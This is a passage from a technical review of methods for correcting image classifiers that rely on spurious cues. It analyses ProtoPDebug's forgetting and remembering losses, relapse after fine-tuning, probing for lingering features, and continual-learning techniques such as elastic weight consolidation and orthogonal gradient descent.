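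Lubana and colleagues give a geometric explanation. Two networks are linearly connected if the loss along the straight line between their weights never rises above a linear interpolation of their own losses. The researchers conjecture that two networks without such a connection, even after their neurons are reordered, must respond to different input features. The conjecture does not imply that linearly connected networks use the same features. Networks trained with and without boxes were connected by curved low-loss paths but not by straight ones. After fine-tuning at a small or medium learning rate, a network stayed linearly connected to its starting point and kept using the box. A large learning rate broke the connection and ended the reliance on the box, but it can also destroy much of what the network had learned.

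If every original training image had carried a box, however, even gentle fine-tuning changed how the network made decisions. Such a network had learned to use only the box, so it had no valid features and had to learn them during fine-tuning.

The method in the last row of the table, connectivity-based fine-tuning, deliberately moves the network away from its starting point. It minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}(D_{\text{clean}};\theta) + \mathbb{E}_t\bigl|\,1-\mathrm{CE}(D_{\text{cue}};\theta_t)\,\bigr| + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl\lVert m_k^{\text{cue}}-m_k^{\text{clean}}\bigr\rVert^2$$

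CE is the cross-entropy, *θ* is the current weights, and *θₜ* is a random point on the straight line between the original and current weights. The middle term keeps the loss near 1 at such points, which puts a barrier between the original and current networks. In the last term, *m* is the average internal vector for class *k*, with or without the cue, and *K* is the number of classes. This term makes the averages with and without the cue alike for each class, so it acts directly on the representation.

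On CIFAR-10, the corrected network made little use of the box. On CIFAR-100, where the box's colour and position together identified one of 100 classes, accuracy was 42.7 per cent without the box and 65.0 per cent with the correct one, so the network still relied on it considerably. The comparison does not cover further training on images with boxes after the correction.

### Old abilities that return quickly

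Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, continued training and measured what returned. They trained small language models to count a letter in a string, and in one setting that letter was almost always *a*. They then fine-tuned the models to count *b*, using strings that contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. A model could solve this task by counting *a* and adding one, and models with little earlier training in counting *b* did well only on strings where that method worked.

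Removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to bring back the counting of *a*. A linear probe could still recover the number of *a*'s from the internal vectors. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had added a "wrapper", a thin local change on top of an ability that remained intact. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii, 2026) describes a related case in language models, where discarding the smaller components of fine-tuning's weight change reduced reliance on shortcuts by up to a factor of five.

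Jain and colleagues then retrained their models on the original task. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, models that had often counted *b* in their first training recovered the old ability within 100 to 1,000 steps of retraining. Models that had rarely counted *b* needed about 3,000. A comparison model first trained to count *b* needed 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*, and learned it only at the higher learning rate. The surviving ability therefore saved about a third of the steps in models that had rarely counted *b*, the setting most like reliance on a spurious cue.

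A second experiment used models that write children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Some corrections had hardly worked, leaving twists in up to 69 per cent of stories. The fairest comparison uses the two models whose rate had dropped to 12 per cent, the same as that of a model never trained on twists.

| Steps of training on twists | Twists removed, higher learning rate | Twists removed, lower learning rate | Never trained on twists |
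|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

The corrected models relearned faster, but the advantage was gone by 3,000 steps. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from a small number of stories. The training data also included direct requests for twists, whereas a spurious cue has to return without being requested, through its usefulness for another task.

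### An attention head that reads text on X-rays

A network can sometimes detect a cue before anyone trains it for the task. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied a vision transformer pre-trained on ordinary photographs. Such a network divides an image into patches, and each of its attention heads sets how much information it takes from each patch. When they gave the network chest X-rays, one of its 144 heads concentrated on the text that hospitals print in the top left corner.

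They counted an X-ray as affected if patches in that corner received, on average, more than twice as much of the head's attention as patches in the centre. Of 200 X-rays, 123 were affected. Painting over the text with the texture of the surrounding tissue increased the head's attention to the lungs by a factor of 1.52 in the affected X-rays and hardly changed it in the others.

Next they fine-tuned the network on X-rays. Of the 123 affected images, 122 were still affected after they trained only the last two of the network's twelve layers, and 121 after they trained all twelve. This is persistence rather than relapse, because the training included no correction to make the network ignore the text.

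Training under the first regime could not alter what the head attended to, because the head sits below the two layers that changed. Full fine-tuning could have altered it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that it did not because the text correlates with disease at particular hospitals, so the loss never penalises reading the text and may even encourage it. But they did not fine-tune on X-rays without text for comparison. They also used only 200 images and smaller learning rates for the lower layers, so the head's weights may have moved very little. The average ratio of corner to lung attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2.

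It is unclear whether the text also influences diagnoses. In a classifier already fine-tuned for diagnosis, switching off the head changed the predictions for 4.9 per cent of affected X-rays and 5.2 per cent of the others. Switching off two other suspicious heads as well raised these figures to 9.8 and 11.7 per cent. Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that other parts of the network carry the same information. The results would fit equally well if the classifier represented the text but did not use it. Comparing diagnoses before and after painting over the text would help to decide between these explanations, but their painting experiment measured only attention.

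### Does a detectable trace predict relapse?

Jain and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they both probed their models and trained them further. The probe lost accuracy only in models that had rarely counted *b* and were fine-tuned at the higher learning rate. Models with little practice at *b* were also the slowest to recover the old ability. Lower probe accuracy therefore went with slower recovery, but the models also differed in their earlier training, and there were only a few settings to compare.

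Much of the other evidence comes from probes alone, in work on machine unlearning, which tries to remove a whole class from a trained network. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that accuracy on the removed class fell to nearly zero within the first few training steps, while a probe on the internal vectors remained almost as accurate as before. This shows that a network can stop predicting a class while still encoding it internally, but not that the class would return under ordinary training.

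A probe score also means little without a baseline. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that a probe identified 98.2 per cent of the images of one class from the original network's vectors, and still identified 45.1 per cent from those of a network retrained as a reference for successful removal. Features that a network learns for other classes evidently help to identify this one. The baseline may be even higher for the blue square, because a network pre-trained on photographs has probably learned to detect coloured shapes before it sees a marked auklet.

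Some recent work on unlearning therefore treats probing and relearning as separate tests. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports both results for each removed class. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) uses a relearning test that trains only the last layer, on images of the remaining classes, and checks whether the removed class reappears. This is closer to relapse, because the later training does not target the old behaviour. But a class still differs from a spurious cue, which can return because it helps predict the labels of the remaining classes.

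A trace of a cue seems to be better evidence of how fast the cue could return than of whether it will. In the two-weight model without noise, the cue is fully available, but its weight stays at zero. Conversely, the story model that had never trained on twists learned to write them once the training data favoured them.

For part-prototype networks with frozen pre-trained layers, a probe of those layers can't predict relapse, because its score for the blue square would be the same before the correction, after it and after a relapse. Those three states differ in how close the part-prototypes lie to the square.

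## The forgetting loss

During fine-tuning, ProtoPDebug's forgetting loss penalises any part-prototype that is close to an example in the forbidden set. This applies both to part-prototypes that matched the square before the correction and to those that start moving towards it during fine-tuning.

### From a flagged patch to a forbidden example

A session begins with a trained network and an empty forbidden set, then alternates between inspection and fine-tuning. In Bontempelli and colleagues' procedure, the person judges each highlighted area separately. If a part-prototype responds to a bird's head in one photograph and to a branch in another, the person flags only the branch. The tool cuts out the box that holds 95 per cent of the flagged activation, or several boxes if the area is in separate pieces. Fine-tuning starts once the person has inspected every part-prototype.

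Forbidding a feature for all classes rather than just one matters more for some features than for others. If the person forbids the blue square only for the auklet, an albatross part-prototype could still match it, but this is unlikely because it would raise the albatross score on marked auklets and so increase the training loss. Sky can help the network recognise several species, so if the person forbids it for one, the network can still use it for the others.

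In the software that Bontempelli and colleagues published, the person presses one key to forbid a patch, another to remember it and a third to move on. The program collects the selected images, and the person then follows the instructions to crop the patches by hand, so a stored patch may not match the 95 per cent box exactly. A second command moves the patches into a folder beside the training data. The next round starts from the previous round's network and uses these patches.

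### What the loss penalises

For *v* classes, the forgetting loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{for}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y=1}^{v}\ \max_{p\in P_y,\; f\in F_y}\ \mathrm{act}(p,f)$$

Here *P_y* is the set of part-prototypes of class *y*, and *F_y* is the forbidden set of that class. For each class, the loss takes the highest activation of any of its part-prototypes on any of its forbidden examples, then averages these values over the classes. Fine-tuning minimises the original training loss plus λ_f times this average. In both bird experiments, Bontempelli and colleagues set λ_f to 100 and did not use the remembering loss.

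The table shows how strongly the loss acts on an auklet part-prototype when the forbidden set contains only the blue square and ε is 0.0001. The slope is how much the activation falls per unit of squared distance.

| Squared distance from the square | Activation | Slope | Slope × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 98 | 9,800 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 | 9.1 | 910 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 5 |
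| 14 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

The push fades quickly with distance. It is about 180 times weaker at a squared distance of 4 than at 0.1. (Bontempelli and colleagues used an ε of 10⁻⁸, which changes the values in the table by about 1 per cent at most. It makes a real difference only for much closer matches, where the highest possible activation is 18.4 instead of 9.2.)

Whether a faded push is still strong enough depends on the opposing pull. If the square is the nearest image part in every auklet photograph, the clustering term draws the part-prototype towards it. That term is proportional to the squared distance, so its slope is constant, and with its weight of 0.5 the pull is 0.5 in the units of the last column. (Each term also contains the auklet's share of the data or of the classes, but these shares are equal and cancel if every class has the same number of images.) Push and pull balance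 at a squared distance of about 13.7, where the part-prototype hardly responds to the square. If λ_f were 1 instead of 100, they would balance at a squared distance of 1, where the activation is 0.69.

Cross-entropy also pulls towards the square as long as the network's auklet predictions are uncertain. This pull acts through the activation, as the forgetting loss does, so the two weaken together. With the weights fixed at 1 and −0.5, cross-entropy's pull is at most 1.5 per unit of activation, compared with 100 for the forgetting loss.

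These figures are approximate because they assume that the stored example has the same vector as the squares in the photographs, and they use the plain clustering term, whereas Bontempelli and colleagues used a variant that averages over the three closest part-prototypes. A part-prototype will also rarely move as far as 13.7, because some other part of the photographs usually becomes nearer than the square before then, and the clustering term pulls the part-prototype there instead. The forgetting loss does not affect whether this other part is the auklet's bill or the sea.

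### Only the worst pair counts

Because the loss takes a maximum, it pushes only one part-prototype per class at a time. Suppose the forbidden set of a class contains a branch and a patch of sky. One part-prototype lies at a squared distance of 0.1 from the branch, which gives an activation of 2.40. Another lies at a squared distance of 1 from the sky, which gives an activation of 0.69. The class contributes 2.40 to the sum, and the loss pushes only the part-prototype near the branch until its activation there drops below 0.69. The loss then starts to push the other one.

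Training therefore has to last long enough for every bad pair to become the worst pair at some point. This requirement is small with the two part-prototypes per class that Bontempelli and colleagues used, but would be larger with the ten that Chen and colleagues used. However, duplicates do no harm, since five cut-outs of the same branch count the same as one. A sum over all pairs would push every bad part-prototype at once, but the penalty would grow with the number of stored examples.

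The gradient is also zero when a part-prototype's vector is identical to the forbidden one, so the part-prototype stays where it is. This is because the gradient with respect to its coordinates is the slope multiplied by twice the difference between the two vectors. In practice the vectors almost certainly differ, and near the forbidden vector even a tiny difference produces a strong gradient.

Bontempelli and colleagues compare the forgetting loss to the separation term, which keeps part-prototypes away from the images of other classes. The separation term uses the squared distance itself, so its push never fades with distance. The forgetting loss's fading push seems better for a correction, because once a part-prototype has left the square, driving it further away would gain nothing and could disturb its match with a genuine feature of the bird.

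The forgetting loss comes from a stricter problem, which is to change the network's parameters as little as possible while making it respond little or not at all to the forbidden set. A strict limit on the response complicates the optimisation, so a penalty replaces it. The final loss also replaces the requirement to stay close to the present parameters with the ordinary training loss. In the bird experiments, the loss therefore protected a valid feature only if that feature helped to classify the training images.

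### Why the forbidden set has to stay

The forbidden set only grows during a session, and each round of fine-tuning uses all of it. If the first correction worked, no part-prototype matches the square in the second inspection, so the person has nothing to flag. If the penalty covered only what was flagged in the latest inspection, the second round of fine-tuning would run without a penalty on the square, even though the squares are still in the photographs.

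A part-prototype that has settled on the auklet's head can stay there, but the square still attracts any part-prototype that matches nothing in particular. At a squared distance of 4, the forgetting loss would push such a part-prototype away ten times as hard as the clustering term could pull it back, but without the forgetting loss it would only be pulled towards the square.

Bontempelli and colleagues write that the forgetting loss keeps the model from relearning a spurious feature in the future. This can only be true of future training that includes the loss. Anyone who fine-tunes the network later therefore needs the forbidden set and the code that applies it, as well as the network.

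The stored examples also have to be updated when the network changes, because a vector represents a blue square only for the layers that produced it. Suppose these layers change during fine-tuning, and the square's vector moves to a squared distance of 4 from the stored one. A part-prototype that matches the new vector exactly then responds to the squares in the photographs with the maximum activation, which is 9.2 for an ε of 0.0001. Its activation on the outdated vector is only 0.22, so a complete relapse would barely raise the forgetting loss. The loss would also keep pushing part-prototypes away from the old position, where the changed layers may now place something useful.

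The published software limits this problem by storing the patches as images, so each round converts them into vectors again using the network it starts from. Bontempelli and colleagues do not specify in the instructions whether the program does this at every training step or only once per round. The choice may have made little difference in their own experiments, since they froze the pre-trained layers. But two small convolutional layers lie between those layers and the part-prototypes, and if these were trained, the vectors could shift within a round.

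Anyone who trains the whole network should convert the patches at every step, which keeps their vectors up to date. However, training can then reduce the loss by changing the layers so that the cut-out gets a different vector, instead of moving the part-prototype. This is a real correction only if the vectors of the squares in whole photographs change in the same way. They may not, because in most part-prototype networks each vector depends on the entire image, so a square without its surroundings has a somewhat different vector from the same square in place.

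Such a mismatch could be one reason the correction was incomplete in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, whose comparison with ProtoPDebug found 21 part-prototypes that still matched coloured patches after the feedback. The competing terms of the training loss could also explain this.

### Feedback on pixels

Before ProtoPDebug, most methods of this kind asked people to mark pixels. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised a model's input gradients, which measure how much a prediction would change if each pixel changed slightly. When they had expert annotations, they penalised the gradients of pixels that should not matter. Without annotations, they used the penalties to train several classifiers with clearly different decision boundaries. On several datasets, their models generalised much better when test conditions differed from training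 conditions.

Bontempelli and colleagues write the version with annotations as

$$\ell_{\mathrm{rrr}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl\lVert (1-m_i)\odot g_i\bigr\rVert^2$$

The mask *mᵢ* is 1 for the relevant pixels of image *i* and 0 for the irrelevant ones, *gᵢ* is the gradient of the predicted probability of the true class, and ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Only gradients on irrelevant pixels remain in the sum. In the two-weight model, the gradient of the prediction with respect to the spurious input is *a*, so a penalty of this kind becomes λ*a*². Like the penalty discussed there, it holds the spurious weight down only while it is part of the loss.

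If reliance is measured by the gradient of a probability, a network that is nearly certain when it identifies marked auklets by their squares may receive hardly any penalty. This is because, with two classes, the probability *p* changes with the difference between the class scores at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*). The rate is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.001 when it is 99.9 per cent certain.

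IAIA-BL, which Barnett and colleagues developed in 2021 for classifying masses in mammograms, applies the same idea to part-prototype networks. It penalises activations instead of gradients:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{iaia}} = \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\sum_{p\in P_{y_i}}\lVert(1-m_i)\odot A_p(x_i)\rVert+\sum_{p\notin P_{y_i}}\lVert A_p(x_i)\rVert\Bigr)$$

*Aₚ(xᵢ)* is the activation map of part-prototype *p*, stretched to the size of the image. The first inner sum penalises part-prototypes of the correct class for responding outside the relevant area. The second penalises part-prototypes of all other classes for responding anywhere, which reinforces the separation term.

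Bontempelli and colleagues object that a mask applies to only one image. If the blue square is in the top left corner of a photograph, the mask excludes that corner. In the next photograph the square may be at the bottom, with the auklet's head in the top left, so a person has to draw a new mask. A forbidden example describes the square's appearance, so it applies wherever the square is.

The objection applies more to image-wide gradients than to IAIA-BL. IAIA-BL uses the same part-prototypes for all photographs, so a mask that pushes a prototype off the square in one photograph also moves it away from similar squares in the others. A few masks have little effect in IAIA-BL at least partly because its loss averages over all *n* images, so three masks among thousands of images get almost no weight. The forgetting loss takes a maximum instead, which gives a single stored example full weight.

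### Coloured squares on three species

The experiment with pasted squares compares the two kinds of feedback directly. It used five bird species, which were three albatrosses, the Groove-billed Ani and the Crested Auklet. Bontempelli and colleagues pasted the squares onto photographs of the Black-footed Albatross, the Laysan Albatross and the auklet. There were 30 training photographs per species, which they rotated, skewed and sheared to produce 900 versions. The test set had 132 photographs without squares.

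ProtoPDebug received three cut-outs, one for each colour. IAIA-BL received either three masks or masks for 5, 20 or 100 per cent of the training images. Bontempelli and colleagues plotted F1 during training, averaged over 15 runs.

| Network | Feedback | F1 on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with squares | None | Far below the network trained without squares |
| IAIA-BL | 3 masks | No better than without feedback |
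| IAIA-BL | Masks on up to 100% of images | Rises with the number of masks, but stays below the network trained without squares |
| ProtoPDebug | 3 cut-outs | Matches the network trained without squares |

Since the remembering loss was off, the network without feedback differs from ProtoPDebug only in lacking the forgetting loss. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the forgetting loss made the difference. For the coloured squares, Bontempelli and colleagues report no runs with other values of λ_f or with a sum in place of the maximum. The only ablation in their appendices is of the remembering loss, on chest X-rays.

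The advantage over IAIA-BL is harder to attribute to the kind of feedback, because the penalties also differed greatly in strength. Suppose a part-prototype has an activation of 2.4 on a square that fills one of the 49 grid cells, which measure 32 by 32 pixels. With the weight of 0.001 that Bontempelli and colleagues used for IAIA-BL, the penalty is 0.001 × 2.4 × 32, or about 0.08, for each marked image with a mask. The forgetting loss gives a penalty of 100 × 2.4 = 240, some 3,000 times as much. By this rough calculation, cross-entropy pulls towards the square more strongly than a full set of IAIA-BL masks pushes away from it, until the network gives auklet images about a 98 per cent probability of being auklets.

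Bontempelli and colleagues chose the low weight after trying four values between 0.001 and 100. They kept the one with the best F1 on the test set, which if anything favours IAIA-BL. The other values gave inconsistent results, possibly because IAIA-BL penalises every response outside the relevant area and every response of the other classes' part-prototypes, so a high weight suppresses much more than the square. A cut-out allows a strong penalty because it marks a single thing to avoid. If this is right, the form of the feedback does matter, but for a different reason from the one Bontempelli and colleagues emphasise.

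The experiment also tests prevention more than correction. All the feedback was available from the start of training, so the network with the forgetting loss never had a chance to rely on the squares before being corrected. The test photographs contained no squares, and as in the two-weight model, such a test can miss a small remaining reliance on them. Adding squares to birds of the wrong species would reveal it. ProtoPDebug also occasionally used water as a cue, which nobody had forbidden.

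### Backgrounds that lay people could recognise

For the experiment with unaltered training photographs, Bontempelli and colleagues looked for the species whose backgrounds were most misleading. They compared a network trained on complete photographs with one trained on the birds without their backgrounds, using test images with swapped backgrounds. They chose the 20 species for which the network trained on complete photographs fell furthest behind, repeated the comparison among those 20, and collected feedback on the five with the largest gap.

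A patch counted as spurious if at least eight of the ten lay participants in that round saw only background in it. Each session took between 9 and 15 minutes. Participants earned a bonus if their answers on five randomly chosen images agreed with at least 80 per cent of the others' answers. This rewarded conformity and may have raised the reported agreement of 96 per cent, but probably only slightly, because it is easy to tell a bird from a branch.

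The table gives the results for the five species. Precision is the share of a part-prototype's strongest activation that falls on the bird, and each of the two part-prototypes has its own value. "Before" means the ordinary network, and "after" means the end of debugging.

| Species | F1 before | F1 after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed Albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.84, 0.84 |
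| Yellow-bellied Flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.73, 0.48 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| Green Violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.27, 0.93 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Seaside Sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Cliff Swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Mean | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

(Bontempelli and colleagues give 0.68 as the mean precision before debugging, but their ten values average 0.72.)

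About four fifths of the gain in F1 comes from two species, the same two that had a part-prototype with less than half of its activation on the bird. The Seaside Sparrow's F1 rose by only 0.01, even though its part-prototypes moved almost entirely onto the bird. A part-prototype can lie on the bird and still match a feature that many sparrows share.

The gain also differed between the first preprint and the final paper. In the preprint, Bontempelli and colleagues reported a mean F1 of 0.62 after debugging. The scores before debugging were identical in both versions, so the difference arose during debugging. F1 for the flycatcher rose by 0.02 in the preprint and by 0.26 in the final paper, while F1 for the swallow fell by 0.02 in the preprint and rose by 0.05 in the final paper. A single debugging session therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a correction will help.

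Some of the improvement may come from longer training rather than the feedback. Each round continues training the previous network, so the debugged network trained for longer than the ordinary one, and Bontempelli and colleagues do not report a network trained equally long without feedback. They also chose the five species where backgrounds did the most damage, so the gain for an average species is probably smaller. The rise in precision is better evidence for the forgetting loss, because longer training on the same photographs would not obviously make a network stop using their backgrounds.

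Bontempelli and colleagues report that the loss, even when active throughout, kept the network from relearning the same features "in most cases", but they do not say how many exceptions there were. Natural backgrounds make the task harder than coloured squares do. Every blue square looks the same, but a thick branch in shadow and a thin one against the sky can have very different vectors. If the second branch's vector is far enough from those of all the stored cut-outs, the loss has little effect on it and the network can use it. Storing cut-outs from several images for each part-prototype helps by narrowing these gaps.

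The stopping rule was also more lenient than it sounds. The researchers accepted a part-prototype if its single most activated image showed no spurious feature. In the last round they accepted every part-prototype, although participants still judged three patches to be pure background.

Neither experiment continued training after switching off the forgetting loss, so neither measures how long a correction lasts without it. The coloured squares would make this easy to test. One could take the corrected network, set λ_f to zero, train it for another 15 epochs on the same marked photographs, and then paste the squares onto birds of the wrong species. Part-prototypes that had come to match a bill or a wing might well continue to do so, while those that had come to match water, or something unrecognisable, would be the most likely to match the square again.

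## The remembering loss and other ways to keep valid features

The forgetting loss moves a part-prototype off the blue square, but the same training steps can weaken the network's response to the auklet's bill, because different features share weights. To a first approximation, a change Δθ in the weights changes the response *r* to a valid feature by

$$\Delta r \approx \nabla_\theta r\cdot\Delta\theta$$

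Suppose a network has two weights, and its response to a bird's bill rises by 2 for each unit of the first and by 1 for each unit of the second. A correction that lowers both weights by 0.1 then lowers the response to the bill by 0.3, even though nobody flagged the bill as a problem. If the network can already recognise auklets by their crests, the ordinary training loss does little to restore its response to the bill.

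The feedback can also be too broad. ProtoPDebug cuts out a box around the flagged area, and if the square is next to the bill, the box may include part of the bill too. The forgetting loss then pushes part-prototypes away from a vector that partly encodes the bill.

Repeated debugging rounds compound the damage, because each round starts from the network the previous one produced. If every round removed 5 per cent of the response to the bill, 77 per cent would remain after five. The person would probably not notice, since the tool displays what the part-prototypes match now, which can reveal a branch the network still uses but not a bill it has stopped using. Gerstenberger and colleagues' network fits this pattern, as its accuracy fell over five rounds with a repelling loss. However, some of that fall may have occurred because the network stopped using backgrounds that happened to help on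 the test photographs.

### What the remembering loss rewards

ProtoPDebug's remedy is the remembering loss, which uses the valid set, the stored cut-outs that a person wants the network to keep using. For *v* classes, Bontempelli and colleagues define it as

$$\ell_{\mathrm{rem}} = -\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y=1}^{v}\ \min_{p\in P_y,\; u\in V_y}\ \mathrm{act}(p,u)$$

*P_y* is the set of part-prototypes of class *y*, and *V_y* is the valid set of that class. For each class, the loss takes the lowest activation of any of its part-prototypes on any of its valid examples. Because of the minus sign, training reduces the loss by raising this activation.

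A small example shows a flaw in the formula. Suppose the auklet has two part-prototypes and two valid examples, a head and a wing, whose vectors are a squared distance of 4 apart. One part-prototype sits exactly on the head and the other on the wing. This is the best possible arrangement, yet the loss uses the head prototype's activation on the wing, which is only 0.22. If both part-prototypes move to the midpoint, each is at a squared distance of 1 from both examples.

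| Position of the two part-prototypes | Lowest activation (the loss uses this) | Best activation on the head | Best activation on the wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on the head, one on the wing | 0.22 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Both at the midpoint | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The loss therefore falls while the match to both features gets much worse. The two part-prototypes also become identical, so the class effectively has one fewer. In general, the loss is lowest when every part-prototype of a class sits at the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses all the valid examples of that class, a point that may not correspond to any part of a bird.

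If the valid set contains only one example, such as the head, the loss also pulls the wing prototype towards the head. Trying to keep one valid feature can therefore erase another.

The flaw seems to have entered when Bontempelli and colleagues simplified their original problem of changing the network as little as possible. They measured the change by adding the squared changes in the backbone and final weights to the squared distances between old and new part-prototypes. They paired each new part-prototype with one old one to minimise the sum of these distances. Because activation rises as distance falls, they then replaced closeness to the old part-prototypes with activation on the valid examples. The final loss therefore no longer pairs each part-prototype with its own target.

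They also compare the remembering loss to the clustering term of the ordinary training loss. But the clustering term uses the best match between an image and the part-prototypes of its class, whereas the remembering loss uses the worst match in the class. A version closer to the clustering term would first find the best part-prototype for each valid example and then take the worst-served example:

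$$-\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y=1}^{v}\ \min_{u\in V_y}\ \max_{p\in P_y}\ \mathrm{act}(p,u)$$

In the example, this version scores the original arrangement at 18.4 and the midpoint at 0.69, so training would leave the part-prototypes where they are. Another option is to tie each valid example to the part-prototype it came from. The software that Bontempelli and colleagues published already records the class, part-prototype and source image of every stored patch in the patch's file name. The software's loss may differ from the printed formula, so anyone who uses it should check the order in which the code takes the minimum and maximum.

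Even a repaired loss would only encourage the network to keep a feature. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* makes this point about ProtoPDebug as a whole. The method's loss terms are designed to meet the user's demands, but they don't guarantee that retraining will meet them.

### Chest X-rays with spurious features everywhere

Bontempelli and colleagues used the remembering loss only on chest X-rays, where the task was to distinguish people with COVID-19 from people with no visible disease. DeGrave and colleagues had shown in 2021 that a classifier trained on the same data relied heavily on traces of how hospitals had taken and annotated the images. With so many spurious features available, a network that is forbidden to use one can switch to another. It may never find the relevant parts of the lungs unless someone points to them, so the researchers stored valid patches as well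 as forbidden ones.

The training set contained 7,390 X-rays without COVID-19 and only 250 with it. The test set came from two other collections and had 1,147 negative and 597 positive images. Each class had two part-prototypes, one of which had practically no activation on any image. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and flagged only obvious mistakes, such as areas outside the body or on the arms and elbows. Deciding which parts of the lungs matter would have required a medical expert.

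The experiment ran for four rounds, starting with one of ordinary training without feedback. F1 on the test images rose from 0.26 to 0.54. To measure what the remembering loss contributed, Bontempelli and colleagues repeated the last two rounds without it.

| Round | F1 with the remembering loss | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Fourth | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The remembering loss seems to have helped, and the gap widened slightly from one round to the next, which is consistent with damage to valid features accumulating. But each figure is a single score, with no estimate of how much it would vary between runs. The forgetting loss was also active throughout, so the experiment does not show whether rewarding activation on the lungs would by itself have drawn the part-prototypes away from the elbows.

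The scores are low in absolute terms. If F1 is the average over the two classes, as in the experiment with coloured squares, a classifier that calls every test image positive scores 0.26, one that calls every image negative scores 0.40, and one that tosses a coin scores about 0.49. The uncorrected network did label too many images as positive, so its 0.26 may mean that it labelled nearly all of them that way. The 0.40 without the remembering loss could similarly come from a network that had stopped recognising COVID-19 at all. On this reading, the corrected network does only a little better than the coin. (If F1 refers to the positive class alone, calling everything positive already scores 0.51.)

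The strength of the remembering loss in this experiment is also unclear. Bontempelli and colleagues give it a weight of 10 in the preprint and 0.01 in the final paper, but F1 rises from 0.26 to 0.54 in both. In the final paper, they also say the loss was off for the first two debugging rounds and active only in the last, which is hard to reconcile with a repeat of two rounds in which both scores changed.

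The difference between the two weights matters a great deal. Like the forgetting loss, the remembering loss acts through the activation, so its force fades with distance. But the remembering loss has to attract part-prototypes, and it pulls least on those farthest away. At a squared distance of 14, a weight of 10 gives a pull of 0.05 per unit of squared distance, and a weight of 0.01 gives 0.00005. The clustering term gives 0.125 at the reduced strength that Bontempelli and colleagues used in the last round.

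Yet they stored valid patches even for part-prototypes with zero activation, in order to raise that activation. In such cases the network has to learn a feature it never used, and a remembering loss with a weight of 0.01 could hardly achieve this when the part-prototype is far from the stored patches. The weight also affects how much the flaw in the formula matters. In the example with the head and the wing, if the clustering term holds each part-prototype at its original place, a remembering loss with a weight of 0.01 would shift them by less than 0.01, while a weight of 10 would bring them together at the midpoint.

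### Holding important weights in place

Researchers in continual learning, who train networks on one task after another, have developed other ways to prevent unwanted forgetting. These methods also apply when the later task is a correction.

The oldest of the methods considered here protects weights. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017), adds this penalty to the loss of the new task:

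$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

*θ\** stands for the weights after the earlier training. *Fᵢ* measures how important weight *i* was for the earlier task. It is the average squared gradient of the log-probability the network assigns to its outputs, so it is large if small changes in the weight alter the predictions a lot. The penalty strongly discourages changes to important weights and leaves the others almost free to change. The distance that Bontempelli and colleagues started from lacks this factor, so it penalizes changes to all weights equally.

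In the network with two weights, the response to the bill is twice as sensitive to the first weight as to the second, so by this measure the first is about four times as important. But elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to each weight separately. If the first weight rises by 0.02 and the second falls by 0.04, the effects cancel and the response to the bill stays the same, but the penalty still applies to both changes.

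### Steps that leave chosen outputs unchanged

Orthogonal gradient descent, a method that Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues published in 2020, looks for such harmless combinations. Before new training starts, it computes the gradient of the network's output for examples whose outputs should stay the same. It then removes from every training step the part that would change those outputs.

In the two-weight network, the correction lowers both weights by 0.1, and the gradient of the response to the bill is (2, 1). Removing the part of the step that lies along this gradient turns (−0.1, −0.1) into (0.02, −0.04). This keeps the response to the bill constant to a first approximation, but it slows the correction. If the original step followed the steepest descent of the correction's loss, the new step reduces that loss only a tenth as much. The more a correction overlaps with a valid feature, the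 less of the step remains after the projection.

Chilkuri and Eliasmith (2022), in *Debugging using Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, applied this method to a faulty classifier of handwritten digits. They used MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, and swapped the labels of all the 2s and 3s in the training set. A small convolutional network with about 20,000 weights, trained on the swapped labels, scored 78 per cent on the correctly labelled test set, compared with 98 per cent when trained on correct labels. Since 2s and 3s make up about a fifth of the digits, the faulty network evidently got nearly all of them wrong and did almost as well as normal on the rest.

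The correction had four steps:

1. Chilkuri and Eliasmith sampled a few hundred training images of the other eight digits. For each image, they computed the gradient of the score of its true class and turned these gradients into a set of perpendicular unit vectors.
2. They computed the gradient of the training loss on 2s and 3s with the right labels.
3. They subtracted from this gradient its component along each of the unit vectors.
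4. They moved the weights a small step, with a learning rate of 0.001, and repeated steps 2 to 4.

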